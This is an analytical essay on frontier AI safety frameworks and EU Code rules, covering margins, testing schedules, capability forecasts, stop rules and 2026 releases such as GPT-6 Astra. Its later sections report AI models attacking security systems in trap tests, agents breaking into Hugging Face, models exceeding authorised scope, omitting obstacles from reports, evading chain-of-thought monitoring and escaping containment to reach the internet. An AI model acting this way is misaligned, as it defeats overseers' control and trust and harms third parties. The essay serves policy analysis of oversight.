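Anthropic had one rule for safeguards that resembles a margin. If someone found a way to get catastrophic help from an ASL-3 model, the company would fix the problem promptly, for example within half the time in which the catastrophe could realistically occur. Under that example, if an attacker needed ten days to cause harm after getting past the filter, Anthropic would have five days to fix the problem. Anthropic would also release a model only if leading experts had spent at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous topic without getting seriously useful help.

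According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would fine-tune each model for dangerous abilities and then test versions with and without safeguards. The difference between the two results gives some idea of how effective the safeguards are, but not of how much less effective they might be against a determined attacker.

Later frameworks remained weak on this point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable requirements for its safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of attacks to succeed. The best score for monitoring dangerous abilities was 64%, and the best for checking that safeguards still worked was 43%. The scores involve judgement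 and cover only what companies wrote down, so a company may test its safeguards more carefully than its framework suggests. But a margin can't be measured without a written minimum. In the worked example, safeguards that remove 95% of the risk have a margin of five points only because they are required to remove at least 90%.

### How later versions changed the figures

In October 2024 Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer. It kept the requirement to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six. Its staff had found that testing every three months left too little time to test thoroughly or improve the methods. This is a good reason, because running a poor test more often does little to correct its errors.

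Anthropic's reason for dropping the buffer is less convincing. It wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer a model should have. But a company that doesn't know how accurate its tests are needs a buffer more, even if the size is partly a guess.

Anthropic replaced the buffer by requiring its staff to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. They would test versions without safety training, forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests, and leave "headroom" in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase before the new safeguards were ready.

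The policy also used an easier test as a warning for a harder one. Anthropic would treat a model as below its threshold for automating AI research if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that cannot do these tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher, so the gap between the two abilities acts as a safety margin. This margin protects against weak testing better than a compute buffer does, because testers would have to misjudge a fairly simple ability for it to fail. However, it stops helping once models can do the easier tasks.

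All this may have given Anthropic as much protection as the sixfold buffer. An outsider cannot tell, because "sufficiently" far below a threshold is not a specified distance.

By late 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to set its testing frequency by both a fixed period and an increase in compute. Google DeepMind had used both in 2024, so it must have dropped at least one. The South Korean company Naver came close, with tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

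METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of twelve frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the same twelve companies at 10% or less for frequency. The results differ because Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule, whereas METR's category is broad enough to include a promise to test before release, which gives no protection against improvements made afterwards.

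Later versions of the frameworks have stricter requirements for safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy required staff to specify beforehand what evidence would show that a released system was still within the accepted risk. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced Safeguards Reports, which set out how OpenAI designs strong safeguards and checks that they work. Anthropic has since organised its policy around Risk Reports, with a section on external review. A company can use these reports to state how far its safeguards might fall short, but it can also report only a list of measures and the average result.

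The Code requires signatories to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories must also update the report when something materially changes what a model can do, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. The report must describe how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, so the AI Office can compare the margin for future improvements with the signatory's plans. Readers of the early frameworks could not make this comparison. The Code does not set a compute interval, so signatories decide how much a model may grow between the lighter tests they run during development.

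### Treating a model as dangerous before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic's October 2024 policy also covered unclear results. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though" the model had crossed it. The rule therefore called for added safeguards before there was proof of danger.

In the worked example, a model needs safeguards once it raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.02 percentage points. Suppose the experts' estimates for a new model range from 0.01 to 0.05 points. A developer that waited for proof that the model crossed the threshold could release it without safeguards. Under Anthropic's rule, a developer would have to add them because part of the range is above the threshold.

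Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treats ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But METR quotes an earlier finding by the company that versions of OpenAI's deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

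In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cyber offence. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats that programming model as High as a precaution. The model was the first OpenAI released with a High classification for cyber offence.

Filters for dangerous biology also block some legitimate researchers, and strong security slows a company's own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted these drawbacks without proof that the safeguards were necessary. A safety margin is meant to make companies act before they have such proof. A company can later remove a filter that proves unnecessary, but leaving out a necessary one could contribute to an attack.

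#### What "cannot rule out" means

Unlike most margins, "cannot rule out" has no defined size. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold. A model classified this way could be far below the threshold, just below it or already above it.

Suppose two models answer every question on a test of laboratory knowledge correctly, but only one could guide a novice through the practical work. The developer cannot tell them apart, so it treats both as dangerous. The safeguards arrive early for the weaker model, which leaves a safety margin, but on time at best for the stronger one. Once models reach the test's maximum score, whether the developer has a margin is therefore partly luck.

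When a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, it is taking a precaution and also admitting that its test can no longer settle the question. The precaution protects against underestimating a model at that threshold but not at the next one up, where a perfect score on an easy test is just as uninformative. Anthropic's policy therefore required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model treated as ASL-3 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra in August 2026, it had no higher cyber level to check against.

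Classifying a model early also provides no margin for safeguards that fail. If the safeguards in the worked example remove only 80% of the risk, the remaining risk is still twice the limit, however early the developer added them.

A company could make "cannot rule out" more informative by publishing the range of its estimates along with the classification. Readers could then see whether one expert in twenty or half of them consider the model over the threshold. The company could also state in advance which test results would let it rule the danger out. If no realistic result would do so, the test does not contribute to the decision.

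### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Running more tests, or analysing one test in several ways, does not necessarily narrow the range of estimates. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three incompatible estimates, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

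Developers have used thresholds based on task length, although a time horizon is not a measure of risk. Anthropic's checkpoint, for example, is software tasks that take two to eight hours, a range that already spans a factor of four. If a threshold fell between METR's lowest and highest readings for a model, whether the model had passed it would depend on which reading was used.

An ordinary error bar would not solve this, because it shows only how much one reading might vary if METR repeated the measurement in the same way with different tasks, not whether that way of measuring is right. A developer that took the middle reading and added a small allowance for chance could still get an estimate well below the highest reading. To keep a margin, it would have to base the decision on the highest reading it could not exclude, or find another kind of evidence, such as a trial of the model on real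 work.

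## Estimates of when the next tier will be reached

Some safeguards take months to build. A developer that starts work on them only when a model reaches a new risk tier has to delay the model or proceed without the safeguards. The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, which can give them earlier warning.

The estimate is for when the company will have such a model, which may be well before it releases one. Even before release, the company's staff can use the model and someone can steal it.

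A probability distribution is more useful for planning than a single date. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within five months, a 50% chance within nine months and a 90% chance within 18 months. The safeguards for that tier take six months to build. If the developer starts building them today, the chance of reaching the tier before they are ready is a little over 10%. If it treats nine months as the deadline and starts in three months, the chance is 50%. A developer with only the nine-month estimate might think the later start was safe.

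Under the text published by the European Commission, signatories must keep the estimates up to date and use "best efforts" to gather relevant information by monitoring their models after release. The AI Office can check the estimates against the plans for new models and safeguards in the Model Report. For example, it could ask why a company that expects to reach its next cyber tier in four months plans no new cyber safeguards.

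### Forecasting in OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI made a similar commitment in December 2023, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It said that many safeguards, such as stronger security, "require adequate lead time to implement". It promised to forecast how risks would develop and to draw up an internal "preparedness roadmap", using research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. The team responsible would put its forecasts in a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal advisory group.

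A forecast could trigger the framework's rules before any model had reached the relevant risk level. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the team discovers a much better way of prompting its models. It recalculates and projects that cyber risk will reach the Critical level "within six months", once a new model finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that keep the remaining risk at High or below.

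In this hypothetical case, the company halts an expensive training run because of a forecast. The Code has a similar rule for risks that a developer can reasonably foresee will soon be unacceptable. The case also shows that one new technique can suddenly bring the estimated date forward without any increase in computing power.

However, the six months were part of the illustration, and the beta framework gave no date for any real risk. It also set no minimum probability for OpenAI to count a model as "forecasted" to reach a level, so two managers who agreed on a 30% chance could have disagreed about whether the rules applied.

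Anthropic and Google DeepMind dealt with lead time mainly through testing intervals and buffers, measured largely in effective compute. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have given it about six months' warning after its tests triggered, assuming the industry's average rate of growth. But a safeguards team also needs to know roughly when to expect that warning.

By April 2025, OpenAI expected that its systems would "soon" be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm. It promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. The prediction held up three months later, when OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk. But "soon" is so vague that the prediction was nearly impossible to get wrong, and it is too vague to plan a security project around.

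Lead time mattered most at the Critical level, because OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards it would need there. Its only rule for that level was to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios reported a rewrite only after OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI may have begun the rewrite long before then, but a dated forecast would have given it a deadline for finishing.

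### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a company could give a more precise estimate. For each risk, it has blanks for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current highest tier, and for the company's justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR kept this section when it revised the template in November 2025.

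A company's forecasts can be checked if they give a probability for each date. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the company should reach about one tier in ten before the 10% date and about half before the 50% date. The Code also accepts a range of dates with no probability, which is harder to check because a company that writes "6 to 18 months" and reaches the tier after four months can say it never claimed to be certain.

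In an earlier edition, based on the Code's third draft, METR asked when the company would reach the "unacceptable" tier. The final Code dropped that tier, and METR now asks when the company will exceed its current highest tier. The newer question is better for planning the next set of safeguards, but the answer depends on how the company spaces its tiers. A company with one very broad tier can truthfully forecast staying in it for years, even if its models become much more dangerous.

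METR's earlier edition also tied forecasts to the decision to scale up. Before each increase, the company would use test results and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to argue that a given amount of extra computing power or time would not take the model past a threshold for which the company lacked adequate security. An outside body would have a fixed number of days to comment, but the company could ignore its advice. The period before scaling up is a good time to ask for a forecast because the company has not yet paid for the training run and can still change its plans cheaply.

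### A forecast from task lengths

In METR's August 2025 template, a model reaches the example cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a developer's best model can so far solve two-hour challenges at the same success rate, the length of challenge it can handle must double twice to reach the tier.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling, but the estimate depends heavily on the period measured.

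| Data used | Doubling time | Time for two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 178 days, about 6 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 262 days, about 9 months |
| Full series since 2019 | 196.5 days | 393 days, about 13 months |

If the safeguards for the tier take eight months to build, the developer should have started two months ago by the first row's estimate, but can wait another five months by the last row's. Both estimates come from the same organisation and the same measurements, and differ only in the year the trend begins.

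The recent data reflect developers' current methods, but they cover fewer models, and a short burst of progress can look like a lasting trend. The full series is longer but includes years when models were far weaker and improved more slowly. A developer could use both periods and give a range of 6 to 13 months, although it should probably make the range wider because the next year may not resemble either period.

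The distance to the tier is also uncertain. If the developer thinks the dangerous level could require tasks two to eight times as long as its model can handle now, the tier could be one to three doublings away. The estimate then ranges from 3 months (one doubling at the fastest rate) to 19 months (three doublings at the slowest).

Measurement errors also affect these estimates. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the time horizon of the developer's model is 20% shorter than measured, reaching the tier requires a fivefold increase instead of a fourfold one. That delays the date by about one month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest. METR later gave three incompatible figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could shift an estimate by much more.

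### Why task length is an imperfect proxy

METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks. Models may improve faster or slower at breaking into a defended network, and there is even less reason to expect the same rate in laboratory biology. For harmful manipulation, task length is hard to define.

The danger implied by a 50% success rate also depends on the setting. If an attack has five stages and the model succeeds at each one half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. That may be enough for a criminal who can try thousands of poorly defended companies, but it may not be enough for a group attacking a single power station, because its first failure could alert the defenders.

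Another difficulty is that the trend follows the best models from any company, whereas the Code calls for each company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. A company completes new models only at intervals. If its next large model will finish training in eight months, the company probably won't reach the next tier in six, unless someone finds a much better way to use its current model. The company knows its training schedule and the results of its unfinished models, so its estimate should be better than an outsider's estimate from a public trend.

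Extending any trend also means assuming that research will continue at roughly the same pace. At OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, models would speed up progress fivefold. If task lengths also grew five times as fast, their doubling time would fall from 89 days to about 18. A company close to its tier for automated AI research therefore has reason to expect to reach the next tier for every other risk sooner.

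### How forecasts have compared with events

METR's figures allow a rough test of the two-doublings example. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could complete 60-minute tasks half the time. At the full-series rate, a model that could do the same with 240-minute tasks, four times as long, would have arrived in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if its figure were reduced by 20%, to 256 minutes, it would still be above 240.

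A developer that had relied on the long-run rate would have been about four months late with its safeguards. The 89-day rate would have put the date in August 2025, about three months too early. This test is lenient on both rates, because METR calculated them afterwards from data that included these two models. A developer that predicts too early a date pays for safeguards before it needs them, while one that predicts too late a date has to choose between delaying its model and running it with too little protection.

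OpenAI's classifications for cyber offence are harder to interpret because nobody has established how much longer a task a Critical model can do than a High one. About seven months passed between the company's first High classification, in February 2026, and its first Critical one, in September, which seems to support the faster trend. But task lengths would grow about fivefold in that time at the 89-day rate and about twofold at the 196.5-day rate, so a forecaster who could choose the distance between the levels after the event could make either trend fit the date.

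The interval also depends on when OpenAI made its decisions. The February classification was a precaution, and Astra may have had its abilities for some time before OpenAI classified it. Even so, OpenAI moved up a whole level in less than the 12 months the Code allows between routine framework assessments. A company that revised its timeline only at those assessments could reach a tier before reviewing its forecast.

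Expert surveys are an alternative to trend lines, but their record so far suggests that they underestimate progress, which is the more dangerous error. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with a strong forecasting record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A company that took the median expert's date as its deadline would therefore risk preparing too late.

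Benchmarks may exaggerate how much experts underestimate the speed of AI progress, since developers work hard to do well on them and a model's usefulness in a real attack may grow more slowly. A company could still allow for this error by planning around the date by which experts see a 10% chance of reaching the next tier, instead of a 50% chance.

### Secrecy, precision and incentives

A timeline estimate can reveal when a company expects to finish its next model and how capable it expects the model to be. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep this private, since it would be valuable to rivals and investors. Under the Code, only the AI Office receives the full estimate, and the AI Act requires it to keep the information confidential. The company may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary of its framework. Information about future plans is also "subject to change"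 under the European Commission's text, so a company does not break a promise if its next model arrives late.

When a company keeps its forecasts private, outsiders can't tell whether they are any good, and the company could hide it if they were always wrong. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing each forecast after its dates have passed, when it would be much less useful to a competitor.

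The Code allows companies to give ranges and requires them to disclose their uncertainties. This deals fairly well with the objection that nobody knows enough to make such estimates and that a precise date would give a false impression of knowledge. Vague estimates may be the greater danger. A company that expects to reach its next tier in "three months to ten years" will almost certainly be right, but it cannot use the estimate to decide when to start work. The Code does not limit the width of a range, so the AI Office would have to challenge the justification for it.

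Companies also have an incentive to forecast late dates. A late date postpones the cost of new safeguards and makes it easier to argue that an unacceptable risk was not foreseeable, and so to avoid the duty to act on it early. Joint forecasts, which the Code permits, could counter this. A company has less reason to bias an estimate for the whole industry than one for itself, and an aggregate conceals each company's plans. But if all the participants rely on the same trend, their forecasts will all be wrong when it changes.

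The AI Office is in the best position to notice a company whose forecasts are consistently too late. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply with the systemic-risk obligations. If each company gave one estimate for each of the four specified risks, the Office would have 20 to 60 estimates to compare with one another and, eventually, with events. But in a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs worried that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and asked the Office to set up a foresight unit. Without such staff, the Office would struggle to tell whether a company had made its estimate carefully or picked a convenient date.

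## The decision to proceed or stop

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable.

Suppose a new model reaches a cyber-offence tier that the company considers acceptable only with a filter, and the filter isn't ready. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* text, the company can keep the model off the market or restrict it, for instance by changing the licence. Before lifting the restriction, the company must finish the filter and determine that the risk is acceptable with it in place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must carry out the assessment at every major deployment decision, including a significant update to a model already on sale.

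A company must reassess its framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk. In each reassessment, it must list any cases in which it didn't follow the framework and explain why.

### Stopping rules before 2025

METR lists a commitment to halt development among the common elements of safety frameworks. The developer promises to stop if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made some version of this promise before 2025, but they tied it to different conditions.

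OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 had the clearest rule. OpenAI scored each model's risk from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if the score was High or lower. Fortune (2025) summarises the release rule as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

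Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would pause training or delay release if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it could meet the particular safety and security requirements for that level of danger. The October 2024 version allowed temporary measures that were quicker to introduce, provided that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy considered them equally protective. If Anthropic could not introduce such measures, it would take stronger steps, such as replacing the model with a less capable one.

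Google DeepMind's commitment was less definite. In May 2024 it promised to draw up a response plan once a model's test results reached an early-warning level. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause release or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to avoid having an unprotected model at a critical level. In 2025 it added a firmer rule that an internal governance body must find the safety argument adequate before general release.

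### Limits on the remaining risk

For example, suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a filter blocks 80% of attempts to get this help. Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was Medium or lower. Anthropic would have had to decide whether its safeguards, including the filter, met its standard. Google DeepMind would have had to write a plan, which could have led to a release, a delay or more tests.

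Only OpenAI's rule required comparing the remaining risk with a limit, as the operator of the chemical plant does. A company can comply with a duty to write a plan even if the plan is inadequate. Anthropic's rule could stop a release, but like a best-available-technology rule, it concerned the safeguards, not the harm that remained.

OpenAI's rule may have been easier to evade than Anthropic's, because "Medium" was defined in words and OpenAI assigned the score itself. A company eager to release the model in the example could persuade itself that blocking 80% of attempts was enough to lower the score from High to Medium. Anthropic's staff would have found it harder to explain away a failure to build a specific security measure that the company had promised.

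### OpenAI's test since April 2025

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated Medium or lower. OpenAI then removed the Medium level from its scale, and it may now release a model with High capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a smaller change than Fortune's summary might suggest, because a model with High capabilities and effective enough safeguards could have been released under either version. But the new version no longer specifies the level to which the risk must fall.

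OpenAI's staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they choose a way to measure its effectiveness and a minimum result. They also assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or improving the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

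The minimum results come close to an acceptance criterion, but OpenAI has published no rule for combining them into a judgement about the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 commentary, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's framework sets two conditions for developing Critical models. OpenAI must halt further development until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. The halt on its own might be very short, because a company could write down a standard in a few days and then need months to build what the standard requires.

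### When competitors have weaker safeguards

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It justifies this marginal-risk clause by arguing that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist refused by one chatbot can get help from another, the refusal prevents little harm, but the filter behind it still obstructs legitimate biologists.

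OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other company has released such a model. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

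Such clauses can revive the "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk climbs in small steps. In the worked example, the limit is 10 added deaths a year. Suppose one company ignores this limit and releases an unprotected model that adds 100. Nine other companies then release similar unprotected models. Each adds only about two deaths, well within the limit, because terrorists can already get the help they need from the first model. The total reaches 118. If the first company then fixes its model, it saves very few lives, because the other nine models still offer the same help.

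OpenAI's conditions partly address this problem. A public announcement makes it harder for total risk to rise unnoticed. But OpenAI would judge the increase in overall risk against a world that already contains the competitor's model, and each of the nine companies could make the same argument. The duty to stay more protective than the competitor prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but a company could comply by blocking 61% of attacks when its competitor blocks 60%.

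OpenAI's baseline for safeguards therefore changes with what its competitors release, unlike its fixed baseline for biological capabilities. Competitors' models can affect the decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges ordinary safeguards. OpenAI has to announce a change only if it invokes the clause, so it could otherwise give a competitor's release some weight without announcing it.

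The AI Office is reportedly reluctant to accept such clauses. This is sensible because Measure 4.2 concerns the risks from the company's own model, and another company's weaker product does not reduce those risks.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic made a broader change in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

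Anthropic's explanation was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. If other companies continued development with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument is strongest for misuse. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, terrorists will soon have the help they want whatever Anthropic does. The argument is much weaker for risks that arise inside the company. If a model might escape control during training, the fact that another company is training a similar one does not make it safer, and the second model adds another chance of an accident.

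Under the new condition, two developers who are level with each other both lack a significant lead, so neither has to stop, even if both lack safeguards and would prefer a pause. Under the old pledge, a lack of safeguards was enough to require stopping. Anthropic could answer that only an agreement or a law can solve this problem, and that a promise it would break under pressure was worth little. But a promise that is awkward to break can still slow a company down, and competitors may find it easier to stop if they know in advance that one of them will.

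Anthropic signed the Code, so it remains bound by Measure 4.2, which makes no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors. The change could still influence what level of risk Anthropic argues is acceptable, since the Code lets the developer set that level.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has since decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. No pledge required the delay, and Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any safety incident. A voluntary delay reduces risk as much as a promised one of the same length, but people outside the company can't predict it or object if it doesn't happen.

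### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026, after concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra. On 7 August, it announced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Other work continued, and OpenAI monitored every use in which Astra acted as an agent.

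Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it specified the controls immediately and so did not need to halt everything. But the April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare those controls with, so OpenAI was deciding which controls were strict enough when it already had the model and wanted to continue working on it.

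OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which amounts to an admission that its written rules did not cover the situation.

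OpenAI estimated that monitoring used additional computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Unlike the larger rules, this one sets in advance both the time limit and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

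#### What decided the release

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. It had also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. The criterion for the classification was written in advance, but experts still had to judge whether these results amounted to "many" critical systems.

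In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release, citing several test results. In tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

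These are large improvements, but OpenAI published no minimum score for any of the tests. Astra would have passed the refusal test if the minimum were 90% and failed if it were 95%. OpenAI's staff may well have set a minimum internally, since the framework requires one for each safeguard. A low score on one test would not necessarily have been decisive, because OpenAI had also added monitoring and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts. Without the minimums and a rule for combining them, readers can see only that Astra's safeguards were better than the previous model's. That doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, especially when the new model can do far more damage with each request that gets through.

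OpenAI also restricted who could use the dangerous abilities. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, then defenders approved through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

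This case shows why a decision rule should concern residual risk, since a rule based only on capability would have treated both versions the same. The Code allows for such a release, as its examples of safeguards include giving vetted users access first and expanding it gradually.

OpenAI went further in this direction with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers of its Daybreak Red programme within weeks. The model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Whether releasing such a model is acceptable depends mainly on how well OpenAI checks its customers, and much less on how often the model refuses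 requests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

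The decision is evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a release even when that disadvantages the company. "The bar" also suggests a fixed standard, and *Path to Astra* had mentioned strengthened alignment "thresholds" for training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, likewise says that the company holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its "safety standards". None of these documents gives a figure that the model missed, such as a limit on how often it may exceed its authorised scope, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test with a fixed pass mark or whether senior staff were uneasy about the results.

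The missing figure became more important with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI had also found that the model had become less resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards, and adjusted its refusals in response.

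GPT-6.2 Astra may have been clearly safer than GPT-6.1 Astra where it mattered, since staying within authorised scope is separate from writing complete reports. Readers could have checked this if OpenAI had published a limit for each behaviour. Without those limits, they have no common measure to explain why OpenAI held back one model and released another with several known weaknesses.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement. Security controls are the only specific safeguards the April 2025 framework lists for that level, though it also has a general requirement to minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI chose to go beyond these specific safeguards by adding monitoring and stronger containment.

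### A stop after an incident

In September, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had gained limited access to the internet during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model did this on 20 September by exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration.

The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are of little help with such a decision. OpenAI had learned that its containment was weaker than it thought, but the model had not necessarily become more capable. Under the Code, an incident of this kind can lead a company to reassess its framework early, and Measure 4.2 applies if the company no longer considers the risk acceptable. Neither document sets a fixed length for a halt or specifies the evidence needed to end one, so a developer would have to include both in its own criteria.

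A company also has to be able to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each research team to build its own switch.

### Rules proposed since September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear operators use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

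By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is not automatic. That month OpenAI still classified GPT-6.2 Astra under the existing High and Critical levels, and thezvi noted that OpenAI had no level above Critical for cyber offence.

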